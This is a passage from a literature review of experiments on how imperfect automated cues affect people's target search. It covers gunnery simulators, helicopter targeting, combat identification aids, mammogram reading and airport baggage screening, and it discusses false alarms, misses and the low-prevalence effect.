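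Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when the figure was hard to see, and so gave up their usual caution about answering "enemy". This trust would be sensible if the display was accurate at long range, but they don't report how accurate it was or what soldiers did when it was wrong. A points system also encouraged fast decisions. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the earlier checkpoint study, so they often decided while the display was still at its least accurate.

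Meyer and Kuchar's calculations imply that showing graded confidence should help a little, but Bartlett and McCarley detected no benefit. There is some evidence that graded marks help with omissions, since Gardony and colleagues cite work by Cunningham and colleagues (2017) in which graded marks reduced attentional tunnelling in searches modelled on medical screening. A graded mark can't help with a type of target that the detector doesn't score at all.

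*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) found that two cues together worked better than one, particularly when the target was outside the person's immediate field of view. NUI Lab reports that a line leading the eye to the target shortened a 360-degree search for several targets by 7.5 seconds. Both gains came from correct cues, so they don't show how incorrect cues affect errors of commission or omission.

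None of these experiments has found a cue format that clearly reduces one error without increasing the other or slowing people down. The picture came closest because it seems to have helped people reject look-alikes, but it slowed their search, and when the cue was right they were less accurate with the picture than with the arrow.

Showing a reference picture of the target alongside an arrow might keep the arrow's speed while making the cue easier to check. In Warden's desktop experiment, when the cues were right, pairing a picture with a precise location cue reduced errors to about 1% and search times to between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds, compared with 5% and 5.2 seconds for the picture alone. But when the software was wrong, both cues indicated the same wrong object, so participants could not use the picture to catch the mistake. A useful test would show the true target in the picture while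 the arrow pointed at something else.

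## Gunnery and shooting simulators: false alarms, misses and stated reliability

Participants in the headset experiments usually had little to do but search. A gunner in an armoured vehicle may also have to talk to the crew and operate a robot from a second screen. A cue can then change both which screen the gunner watches and what they notice in the scene.

The US Army once planned a combat vehicle with a crew of three and no dedicated robot operator. In a model of the crew's workload, the gunner appeared to have the most spare capacity, but sometimes stopped looking for targets to deal with the robot. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested how people handled both jobs with imperfect cues. A related book chapter, *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, also covers an earlier experiment with perfect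 cues.

### Civilians that the cues did not cover

In the earlier experiment, 20 students each completed six 15-minute scenarios in a simulated vehicle travelling along a 4.3-kilometre route. Each route had ten enemy soldiers with guns and ten unarmed civilians. The students had to engage the soldiers and report the civilians aloud. Meanwhile, they searched for other targets with the robot and answered a recorded question every 33 seconds.

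In some scenarios, students wore a belt with eight vibrating pads that showed the direction of each enemy soldier. A buzz at the spine meant the soldier was directly behind, and the buzz moved around the waist as the student turned the turret. Other scenarios added a visual cue, an icon around a small diagram of the vehicle in the corner of the gunnery screen. The cues marked every enemy soldier and no civilians.

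With cues, students found significantly more of the soldiers (over 84%). They also found more targets while steering the robot, answered more questions correctly and reported a lower workload. But they found only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without cues.

This is good evidence that cues can cause omissions, because the same students drove equivalent routes with and without cues. Civilians were as common as soldiers, so, unlike the nuclear device, they were not a surprise, and reporting one thing did not end the trial. The students probably turned to the gunnery screen when the belt buzzed and then went back to the robot, which left less time to notice anything else near the vehicle.

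The students may have made a reasonable trade-off, depending on how much a missed civilian matters compared with a missed target on the robot's screen. A real gunner would have more reason to care where the civilians were before firing.

Students found the fewest civilians with the belt alone and somewhat more with the belt and icon together. The icon was on the gunnery screen, so looking at it may have given them a chance to notice a civilian. Designers like touch cues because they leave the eyes free, but here the students seem to have looked at the robot instead of the gunnery screen.

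### Two kinds of "60% reliable"

In the second experiment, Chen and Terrence gave 12 students cues that were prone to false alarms and another 12 cues that were prone to misses. Both groups had the belt and the icon. Chen and Terrence describe both systems as 60% reliable, because each gave the correct output on 12 of 20 occasions:

| | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers with a cue | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
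| False cues | 8 | 0 |
| Share of cues that were right | 56% | 100% |
| Correct outputs, of 20 | 12 | 12 |

Each student completed three scenarios with different robot tasks. They watched video from a robot that drove itself, checked both still images and video from a semi-autonomous robot, or steered the robot with a joystick.

| Robot task | Soldiers found: false-alarm-prone | Soldiers found: miss-prone | Civilians found: false-alarm-prone | Civilians found: miss-prone | Robot's targets found: false-alarm-prone | Robot's targets found: miss-prone |
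|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% | 91% | 91% |
| Checking images | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% | 64% | 74% |
| Steering | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% | 77% | 64% |

On average, students found 66% of the soldiers with false-alarm-prone cues and 55% with miss-prone cues, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that false alarms are generally less harmful than misses, because the false-alarm-prone cues gave the direction of all ten soldiers, while the miss-prone cues gave the direction of only two. The 60% figure doesn't reflect this imbalance because it counts a correct silence the same as a correct cue.

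The groups also missed soldiers in different ways. Students with false-alarm-prone cues missed 34% of the soldiers, even though every soldier had a cue. Miss-prone cues marked only two of the ten soldiers, and most of the misses in that group were errors of omission, in which the soldier had no cue. If these students found both cued soldiers, they found about 43% of the other eight. They found civilians, who never had cues, at a similar rate (49%).

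The second experiment had no unaided condition, so it is unclear how many of those omissions the cues caused. It also provides little evidence about errors of commission. A false cue sent the student to a place with no enemy soldier, but one look could be enough to see that, so false cues mainly slowed these gunners down. The published results count the targets that students found but do not report how often they fired at something else.

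That disadvantage seems to have been greater for people with weaker spatial skills, as measured by tests such as comparing rotated cubes. With false-alarm-prone cues, students with lower scores found 57% of the soldiers and those with higher scores found 75%. With miss-prone cues, the figures were 54% and 56%. When there were more cues, students turned the turret more often to check a direction, which may be harder for people who have trouble keeping track of where things are. Each of these groups had only six people.

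### Attentional control

Chen and Terrence also gave students a 21-item questionnaire on how well they could concentrate and switch between tasks. They divided the students into those with lower and higher "perceived attentional control". The share of soldiers found, averaged over the three robot tasks, was:

| | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attentional control | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
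| Higher attentional control | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Students with lower attentional control did much better with false-alarm-prone cues than with miss-prone cues, but the type of cue made almost no difference to students with higher attentional control. The book chapter describes the higher-control students as doing about equally well with both types, but the 2008 report describes them as doing better with miss-prone cues.

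The statistical analysis may explain the discrepancy, because it also divided the students by spatial ability. This produced eight small groups, two with just one person each. If each group counts equally, as is common in this kind of analysis, students with higher attentional control found 53% of the soldiers when the cues were prone to false alarms and 70% when they were prone to misses. One very successful student strongly influences the 70% figure. The interaction between cue type and attentional control was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that false alarms are worse for people who are good at switching tasks.

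Among students with miss-prone cues, those with lower attentional control found fewer of the soldiers as the robot task became harder: 60% while watching video, 49% while checking images and 40% while steering. The others found between 60% and 64% in all three tasks. Chen and Terrence conclude that people with lower attentional control relied too much on the cues when they were busy.

They may have been overloaded. Someone who struggles to divide their attention will look at the gunnery screen less often while steering a robot, whatever they believe about the cues. A belt that buzzes for every soldier would help that person far more than one that buzzes for two in ten. The trust questionnaires fit this explanation slightly better, since the two groups reported similar trust in the system. An unaided condition would have helped distinguish overload from over-reliance.

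The results for civilians are less certain than Chen and Terrence suggest. They describe a significant interaction in which only students with higher attentional control found more civilians when the cues were miss-prone. But their test statistic is 3.6, and the usual threshold for significance is about 4.5.

### Do false alarms and misses affect different habits?

According to a popular theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. If so, a gunner whose belt often buzzes when there is no target should still be willing to work on the robot task while the belt is quiet. A gunner whose belt often fails to buzz for a target should keep checking the gunnery screen and so do worse on the robot task.

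Chen and Terrence review several experiments in which people monitored simulated drones for system failures while doing other tasks. The results of Wickens, Dixon, Goh and Hammer (2005) and Dixon and Wickens (2006) mostly matched the theory. False alarms hurt the monitoring task that the alerts supported, and misses hurt the other tasks more. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms hurt the monitoring task more than misses did, and hurt the other tasks at least as much. They concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, because people lose trust in the whole system.

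Frequent false alarms could harm performance on other tasks even if people still trust the system and rely on it fully when it gives no alert, because they usually have to stop their other tasks to check a false alarm before they can dismiss it. To show that reliance has fallen, a researcher would have to show that people look at the raw data more often when there is no alert, for example by tracking their eyes.

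The gunnery results only partly match the theory. When students had to steer, they found more of the robot's targets with false-alarm-prone cues, as the theory predicts, but the trend reversed when they checked images. With miss-prone cues, they found more civilians, which suggests they watched the gunnery screen more, but the overall difference was not significant.

Wickens and Colcombe found that compliance and reliance changed together. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor inside a box while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. The alert system was right about 75% of the time. For every 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. The researchers treated a quick response to an alerted conflict as a sign of compliance, and a slow response to a conflict the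 system had missed as a sign of reliance.

According to the theory, the pilots in the second experiment should have complied less and relied more. With a simple on-off alert, they seem to have done more of both. With a three-level alert that could also signal a possible conflict, the pattern changed slightly in the opposite direction. These pilots also kept the cursor on target better and were much better at detecting conflicts, with a d' of 3.38 compared with 1.89 in the first experiment. The alert's d' had risen only from 1.33 to 1.54, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the pilots' improvement.

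The high prevalence of conflicts may explain why compliance didn't fall. About half of the aircraft were on a conflicting path, so alerts were correct 78% of the time in the first experiment and 72% in the second. Pilots therefore had little reason to take alerts less seriously in the second experiment. Silence became safer to rely on, because the share of silent cases that were conflicts fell from 29% to 18%. If conflicts had been rare, quadrupling the ratio of false alarms to misses would have made most alerts false, and pilots might well have started to ignore them.

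The meaning of a cue, and of silence, differed much more between the groups in the gunnery experiment. Miss-prone cues were always right, while false-alarm-prone cues were right 56% of the time. When the belt stayed silent, a soldier was present on 8 of 18 occasions with miss-prone cues but never with false-alarm-prone cues. A student in the false-alarm-prone group who knew this could have ignored the gunnery screen until the belt buzzed, at least when looking for soldiers. But according to the book chapter, the researchers told participants that the cues were unreliable, and a gunner who knows only that can't tell whether to distrust the buzz or the silence.

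### What "unknown" should mean to a rifleman

Riflemen face a similar problem with electronic aids for telling friend from foe. The soldier points a device on the rifle at someone, and the device sends out a signal. If that person is wearing a working transponder, the transponder replies and the device indicates "friend". If there is no reply, the device indicates "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

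In an invented example, a soldier meets 100 friends and 100 enemies and has a d' of 2 when judging them by eye. If 25 friends have faulty transponders, the device gives 125 "unknown" replies, 80% for enemies. If 50 are faulty, only 67% of the "unknown" replies are for enemies. The table assumes that shooting at a friend and failing to engage an enemy are equally bad, and that the soldier never shoots at anyone the device identifies as a friend.

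| How the soldier uses "unknown" | 80% reliable: friends shot at | 80% reliable: enemies missed | 67% reliable: friends shot at | 67% reliable: enemies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ignores it and judges by eye | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Treats it as "enemy" | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ideal observer | 9 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Treating "unknown" as "enemy" leads to more friendly fire than having no aid. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) call relying too much on such an aid misuse and relying on it too little disuse. In this example, misuse is far more dangerous. Disuse adds few errors when the reply is 67% reliable, since a soldier who judges by eye makes 24 errors and the ideal observer makes 22.

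An aid's effect depends on the penalties for each kind of error as well as on its reliability. If shooting at a friend is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, an ideal observer without an aid would shoot at 1.6 friends and miss 56 enemies. With the 80%-reliable aid, the same observer would shoot at 1.8 friends and miss 29 enemies. The aid is very useful because it nearly halves the number of missed enemies, but a trial that counted only friendly fire would show no benefit.

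Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments by Canadian military researchers on reliability and trust in a simulated aid of this kind. Participants' trust did not necessarily match the aid's reliability, but it still guided how they used the aid. A soldier with the wrong impression of an "unknown" reply could therefore fall in any row of the table.

In the third experiment, the display showed the aid's reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single graphic showed both the aid's reply and its reliability than when the two were shown separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when the graphic was degraded to indicate lower reliability, perhaps because a degraded graphic prompted them to look harder at the person.

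More appropriate reliance can increase friendly fire. In the example, if soldiers who had been ignoring an 80%-reliable "unknown" learned to use it ideally, the number of friends shot at would rise from 4 to 9, while missed enemies would fall from 16 to 5. Whether a commander would want that depends on the penalties for each kind of error, so soldiers need to know those as well as the reliability of the reply.

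*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate. It also did not add to the benefit of greater transparency about the advice.

### A detector that favours one side

Software that only marks people can also provide information about who they are. A detector might find enemy soldiers more easily than friendly ones because of their uniforms. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) studied this in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*. In an immersive virtual environment, 28 soldiers detected and identified simulated people with and without a detector, in day and night scenes. The detector was more likely to mark hostile people, more likely to mark friendly people, or equally likely to mark either.

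The marks helped soldiers detect people, especially at night, when the task was harder. Soldiers were also better at telling friend from foe when the person had a mark, possibly because they found marked people sooner and had longer to study them.

The participants' criterion for calling a marked person hostile moved in the right direction when the detector was biased, but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar described the same "sluggish beta" in earlier experiments. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a detector's known bias may help them identify targets.

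A small shift matters less when the bias is small. Suppose a detector marks 90% of hostile people and 60% of friendly ones. A mark then multiplies the odds that someone is hostile by 1.5. For a soldier with a d' of 2, the ideal criterion would move by only 0.2, and moving half as far would make almost no difference to performance. A soldier who had to work out the bias from experience would also be right to shift cautiously.

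In this example, the absence of a mark is more informative than its presence. The detector leaves 40% of friendly people unmarked but only 10% of hostile people, so an unmarked person's odds of being hostile fall by a factor of four. A soldier who was told only that "marked people are more likely to be hostile" might not realise this.

### Aviators who had time to check

Few simulator studies record whether participants ever saw the targets they missed. De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, recorded this for 12 Army Apache attack helicopter pilots. In each trial, the helicopter rose from behind cover, an infrared sensor scanned the area, and the pilot listed the vehicles there. In the manual condition, the pilot moved the sensor by hand while the helicopter was exposed. In the aided conditions, software scanned the area and marked possible targets,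 and the pilot checked most of them after the helicopter had dropped back behind cover.

The software marked either 60% or 90% of the targets. One version used infrared alone, and the other combined it with radar. The average number of false cues per scan ranged from 0.6 to 19.8. The software also suggested each target's vehicle type, but this label was right only 60% of the time.

Aiding reduced the time the helicopter was exposed from 258 seconds to between 37 and 61 seconds. The pilots missed only 42 of 3,095 targets in the whole experiment, with no difference between the manual and aided systems. If De Maio and Becker spread the trials evenly over the conditions, the software left about 600 targets unmarked. Even if all 42 misses were among those, the pilots overlooked only about 7% of the unmarked targets, whereas students in the gunnery experiment overlooked more than half.

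The pilots had several advantages. The vehicles stood still, usually in formation, and showed up clearly in the infrared pictures. Pilots could study the pictures for as long as they liked, with no robot to steer, and took about four minutes to complete each list. They were also experienced crew, while the gunners were students.

More than half of the targets that pilots missed with the aided systems had never appeared on their screens. The software first showed close-up pictures of up to 18 detections, which pilots could accept or reject with one touch each. To look for unmarked targets, they had to step through 92 separate sensor pictures, which they found slow and monotonous. They tended to check only the area around the main group of vehicles. The assigned area was 270 square degrees. In sample scans, pilots viewed 48 to just over 100 square degrees with the aided systems and 150 to more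 than 400 in the manual condition.

These were errors of omission, but they may not have come from trusting the software too much, since the display made searching for unmarked targets tedious. Lowering the detection threshold reduced the share of missed targets that pilots had never seen, but pilots took longer to work through the lists because they had more false cues to reject. De Maio and Becker recommended first giving the display a wider view, so that crews could quickly search for anything the software had missed, and then choosing a threshold.

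The pilots made many more errors of the opposite kind, listing an average of 0.82 non-targets per trial, or about 340 in total. Most were objects that looked like targets, such as wrecked vehicles. The software's marks did not make the pilots more likely to accept objects that were easy to tell from vehicles, but they may still have affected how the pilots judged the wrecks.

De Maio and Becker report that pilots accepted slightly fewer false targets with the combined infrared and radar system, but its scenes also contained fewer non-targets to mistake for real ones. They had varied the software's false-alarm rate by changing the number of non-targets in the scene. There were one or five non-targets in the combined system's scenes, six or 22 in the infrared system's, and always 22 in the manual scenes.

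Allowing for this also changes the comparison with manual search. Pilots accepted about 0.7 non-targets per trial with the aided systems and 1.25 without them. If the trials were evenly spread, this amounts to about 8% of the non-targets in the aided scenes and 6% of those in the manual scenes. The lower count with the aided systems is therefore poor evidence that the cues prevented errors of commission. The percentages don't prove that the cues caused such errors either, because the scenes may have contained different mixtures of rocks and wrecks.

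### High workload, but no danger and little waiting

Simulators let researchers raise a person's workload without changing the cues. According to the book chapter, adding a robot to the gunner's duties reduced target detection by about 30% in an experiment by Chen and Joyner (2009). If a field trial introduced new software and new duties together, researchers could easily mistake a loss of that size for an effect of poor cues.

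The consequences of mistakes are harder to reproduce. Students paid by the hour were in no danger from a soldier they overlooked, and nobody was hurt if they fired at a civilian. Wickens and Colcombe told pilots to give slightly more weight to tracking than to spotting conflicts, but most of these experiments did not specify how much worse one error was than another. Danger could make a crew check each cue more carefully, or make them feel they have no time to check. The pilots took more than four minutes to search manually, which De Maio and Becker say would be too long to stay exposed in combat.

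Simulated missions are also unusually busy. The gunners met an enemy soldier about every 90 seconds, and the student pilots saw a new aircraft every ten seconds. Such frequent targets keep people alert and let them learn quickly how reliable the cues are. They also raise the cues' predictive value. If the gunnery route had had one enemy soldier instead of ten, and the same eight false cues, only one cue in nine would have been correct.

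## Medical, baggage and laboratory searches: rare targets and searches that stop early

A drone operator may watch empty roads for days before a vehicle of interest appears. Cueing experiments rarely reproduce this rarity, because scenes without targets take up participants' time without providing data on missed targets. At a prevalence of 2%, showing each participant 20 targets requires 1,000 scenes. See and colleagues instead put a launcher in every picture, and Graybeal and colleagues put a gunman in every scene.

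Most of the evidence on rare targets therefore comes from research on cancer screening and airport security. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas most laboratory searches have a target on at least half the trials. Weapons are so rare in cabin baggage that airports project images of them into X-rays of real bags. Even with these images, only about 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain a weapon (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*).

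### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool among overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but up to 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017, *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*). Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six of the service's radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session. Part of this difference may have come from radiologists reading more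 carefully because they knew they were taking part in a study, rather than from prevalence.

The leading account gives two reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, as an ideal observer would, and they spend less time searching before deciding that nothing is there.

A stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms, and earlier quitting should shorten the time people spend on empty images. Kunar and colleagues looked for both effects in an experiment where 24 members of the public searched mammograms for one particular cancer that the researchers had pasted in. Participants missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did. There were too few false alarms to show a reliable change, but people gave up on empty images sooner when cancers were rare, after 0.93 seconds instead of 1.04.

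Some studies of medical images have found no effect of prevalence. Kunar and colleagues cite one by Gur and colleagues (2003), which measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. That area reflects how well radiologists separate normal from abnormal images, regardless of their criterion for calling an image abnormal. It would therefore stay the same even if they adopted a stricter criterion and missed more abnormalities.

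People can miss rare targets more often without quitting earlier. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T attached to one side. They missed a larger share of the Ts when 10% of trials had one than when 50% did, but they didn't spend less time on the trials without one. The same may be true of a drone operator who has to steer a camera around buildings.

Boredom may explain much of what remains. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of prevalence on accuracy in the majority of their analyses. People whose minds had wandered also took longer on empty displays,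 rather than quitting early. Mind wandering and early quitting call for different measures, since a rule that makes operators look for longer won't help someone whose mind is wandering.

Feedback also matters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people learn how rare the targets are. But feedback can't be essential, because the effect also appeared in Kunar's and Dewis's participants, who received none. Kunar and colleagues had told theirs the prevalence in advance.

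### Cancers that the software did not mark

Kunar and colleagues then added imperfect cues. Another 24 people searched for the same cancer, but some images had a red box that supposedly came from detection software. Of the images with cancer, 60% had the box on the cancer, 20% had it in the wrong place and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the images without cancer also had a box. Each person saw 5,000 images at 2% prevalence, spread over five sessions, and 200 at 50% prevalence.

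| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| All images with the software | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| Earlier group without the software | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were rare, people missed a quarter of the cancers that had no box, significantly more than the 10.2% that the earlier group missed unaided. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the boxes. The fourth row of the table combines the three kinds of image, weighted by how often they occurred. At 2% prevalence, the harm from missing and misplaced boxes cancelled out the benefit of the correct ones, and people missed about as many cancers overall as the group without software.

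People seem to have missed more cancers in unmarked images because they looked less carefully, not because they demanded more evidence. Demanding more evidence would have been rational, since fewer than 1 in 180 unmarked images contained a cancer, but it should also have reduced false alarms. False alarms instead rose from 0.2% of empty images in the unaided group to 2.0% of unmarked ones in the aided group. Those rates imply that d' fell from about 4.1 to 2.7, while the criterion barely changed (0.8 and 0.7). People also spent less time on empty images, 0.67 seconds compared with 0.93.

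The two groups in this comparison were different people, and the aided group saw five times as many images at low prevalence, so boredom or practice could explain some of the haste. An unaided block for the aided group would have settled this.

The 14.8% for misplaced boxes may be too low. Participants didn't have to say where the cancer was, so accepting a misplaced box counted as a hit. They probably did this rarely with a single familiar cancer, since they reported a cancer on only 2.8% of the images that had a box but no cancer.

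It was probably more common in a later experiment in which people searched for any of four cancers and four harmless masses. When cancers and harmless masses each appeared in 2% of images, participants reported a mass on 47% of the empty images with a box and 32% of those without, so a false box led to more errors of commission. People missed 24% of the cancers when the box was in the wrong place, 16% when there was no box and 3% when the box was on the cancer.

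After reporting a mass, participants had to say whether it was cancerous. They were right about 60% of the cancers when the box was misplaced and 74% when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed anything outside the box was harmless. Some people may instead have missed the cancer and classified the tissue in the box, which would be little better than guessing.

This later experiment found no effect of prevalence on misses. Its participants missed many unmarked cancers even when masses were common, and so did a separate group who saw only the high-prevalence images. The result does not show that cues protect people from the effects of rarity, because the participants in the main experiment may have been unusually ready to report a mass. They raised false alarms on more than a quarter of unmarked images at both levels of prevalence, compared with 7% for the separate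 group.

### False cues that end a search

A cue can also lead people to search less of a display by giving them somewhere to look first. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of people searching for a T among Ls, with circles marking suspected targets. People looked at less of the display when there were circles. They were also more likely to miss a T when a circle marked something else, although their searches were not detectably shorter.

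An online experiment with 163 participants tested whether this depends on how accurate the cues are. A T was present on a third of the trials. One group had no cues. For a second group, a red circle marked the T on 75% of the trials that had one and an L on the other 25%. For a third group, the circle marked the T on 25% of these trials and an L on 75%. Half the trials without a T also had a circle, which marked an L.

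| | No cues | Circle on 25% of targets | Circle on 75% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when the circle was on an L | n/a | 62% | 42% |
| Seconds spent on trials with no T but a circle on an L | n/a | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Seconds spent on trials with no T and no circle | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The better cues helped people overall but made a false circle much more harmful. Poor cues did no detectable harm. People with the better cues also gave up sooner on displays without a circle, so a general habit of stopping early accounted for most of the time they saved. A false circle shortened the search by only another quarter of a second.

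Stopping early made some sense. When the circle was on an L, there was a T elsewhere on 20% of trials for people with the better cues and 43% for those with the poorer ones. Participants estimated 23% and 37%, so they had roughly learned the odds. But they could have searched for a few more seconds with no penalty except the extra time. A soldier looking for a missile launcher would usually want to keep searching.

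People neglect uncued items even when they have to decide about every item. In *Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015), participants classified each item in a 5 × 5 grid as intact or faulty, sometimes with the help of imperfect cues. Eye tracking showed that they mainly scanned the cued items and tended to look at them for longer, so they in effect relied on the cues to classify the items they skipped. Their decisions still improved with the cues, and they reported less effort when the cues were highly valid.

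### Knives in bags marked for explosives

Professional screeners can make similar errors. Huegli and colleagues tested airport screeners on 534 X-ray images of bags and analysed data from 99 of the screeners. Bombs were in 12% of the bags, guns in 6% and knives in 6%. Software put a red frame around possible explosives. It framed 75% of the bombs and made 32 false marks. The false marks were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame for a second, and split evenly between the two for a third. Screeners had 15 seconds per bag and had to click on any weapon they found, so accepting a misplaced frame didn't count as a hit.

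Both groups that saw misplaced frames found fewer of the knives, by about eight percentage points. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The software was not meant to mark knives, so the missed knives resemble the civilians that gunners overlooked when their cues marked only enemy soldiers.

The cause of the missed knives is uncertain. The second group had misplaced frames on 16 of the 32 bags with knives, and the third group on eight. If each frame caused misses only in its own bag, the third group's knife detection should have fallen about half as much, but it was no better than the second group's. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group may have learned that a false frame meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag, while those in the third group could not rely on this. The groups may also have differed by chance, and none of them worked without the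 software.

Huegli and colleagues expect the harm to be greater at real checkpoints, where weapons are rarer than the 24% prevalence in their test. This is plausible, but they did not vary prevalence to test it.

### Targets never seen and targets rejected

Two operators can miss the same vehicle for different reasons. Hartzell (2017), in *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, describes how radiology researchers use eye tracking to distinguish three kinds of miss:

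- in a scanning error, the person never looks at the target;
- in a recognition error, they look at it too briefly to judge it;
- in a decision error, they look long enough to judge it (about a second, as a rule of thumb) and still reject it.

Dewis and colleagues report that when targets are rare, most misses are scanning errors. When people do look at a rare target, they are also more likely to reject it than they would a common one. Misses in unmarked areas are probably mostly scanning errors too, since cues draw people's eyes elsewhere.

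When readers miss a target that was correctly cued, they are more likely to have rejected the cue than to have overlooked it. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) found that radiologists acted on only 30% of the software's correct marks. Such software can make about one false mark for every two mammograms, so only around one mark in 100 may be on a cancer. Radiologists therefore get into the habit of dismissing nearly all marks. This is the cry-wolf effect, and covering more of the image would not reduce it.

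To reduce scanning errors, people need to look at the rest of the scene. One option is to withhold the marks until they have searched alone. Radiologists call this second-reader use, while in concurrent use the marks are shown from the start. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that concurrent marks may change how a radiologist searches from the beginning. Second-reader use takes longer, so a gunner may not have time for it, but an imagery analyst often would.

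Slowing people down has not been enough to prevent misses. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which the low-prevalence effect persisted even though people had to wait before answering. People who have found one target may also miss a second. Hartzell reports that setting a minimum search time, directing attention to unexamined areas and using checklists all failed to reduce these second-target misses significantly.

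Hartzell's own experiment suggests a reason. Thirty-six students learned which symbols tended to come before one target and which before two, then searched displays of coloured letters. When they had less reason to expect a second target, they searched more briefly and missed second targets more often. A crew that expects a lone tank may therefore stop looking once the software has found one, and a checklist wouldn't change that expectation.

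People who reject targets need either better evidence or a more lenient criterion. A closer view or a reference picture could provide the evidence. To make people more lenient, researchers have inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback into long searches with few targets. Caruso and colleagues report that people then stayed more willing to say "target" in the next low-prevalence block. Misleading feedback that exaggerates misses can also make people more lenient, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that it reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. A more lenient criterion also produces more false alarms, which may be acceptable in cancer screening, where the next step is another test, but are less acceptable when a crew's next step is to fire.

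Marks graded by the software's confidence seem to help a little, but people still miss more targets when targets are rare. When twelve people judged patches of coloured dots, graded marks gave slightly better overall performance than all-or-nothing marks, whether targets appeared on 50% or 10% of trials. With every kind of mark, people missed more targets at the 10% rate.

Adding more people can increase errors if they all share the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled sets of images that contained the target at different rates. Individuals missed more targets as prevalence fell, and so did crowds when their answers were combined. Combining more answers usually reduced misses, but not in one condition with 10% prevalence, where individuals already missed more than half the targets. If five people each have an independent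 30% chance of missing a target, a majority of them will miss it 16% of the time, but this rises to 68% if each has a 60% chance. Taking a second look whenever any one person reports a target would avoid this problem, but it would also pass on every individual's false alarms.

### From screening rooms to military crews

Training is unlikely to make soldiers immune to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, who search professionally. Its size in a military crew is much harder to predict, because the crew's work differs from theirs in several ways.

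Baggage screeners learn more about their mistakes than many crews do. When an airport adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag, it can tell the screener at once whether they caught it. Radiologists may not learn of a missed cancer until the patient's next screening, up to three years later, and a crew may never learn of a vehicle it overlooked. With so little feedback, crews may not become as reluctant to report targets as people in some laboratory studies, but they also have little chance to discover what the software fails to mark.

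Results on early quitting apply best to analysts working through still images, which, like mammograms, stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. In live drone video, a vehicle may cross a gap between trees in three seconds, and an operator who looks away interrupts the search rather than ending it. Mind wandering may therefore be a greater danger there than early quitting.

Prevalence can also change suddenly, as when a quiet sector fills with vehicles within an hour. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people's criterion lags behind changes in prevalence. A crew that had become strict during the quiet period could therefore reject correct cues at the start of an attack. After an exercise full of targets, a crew might be too ready to accept false cues on an empty road.

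Unlike tumours and pocket knives, an enemy can also adapt to the software. If an enemy learns which vehicles or angles the detector misses, they can make unmarked targets more common where crews search least. Decoys would add false cues until crews began to dismiss the correct ones. A screening experiment with a fixed rate of random errors can't show how quickly a crew would notice either tactic.

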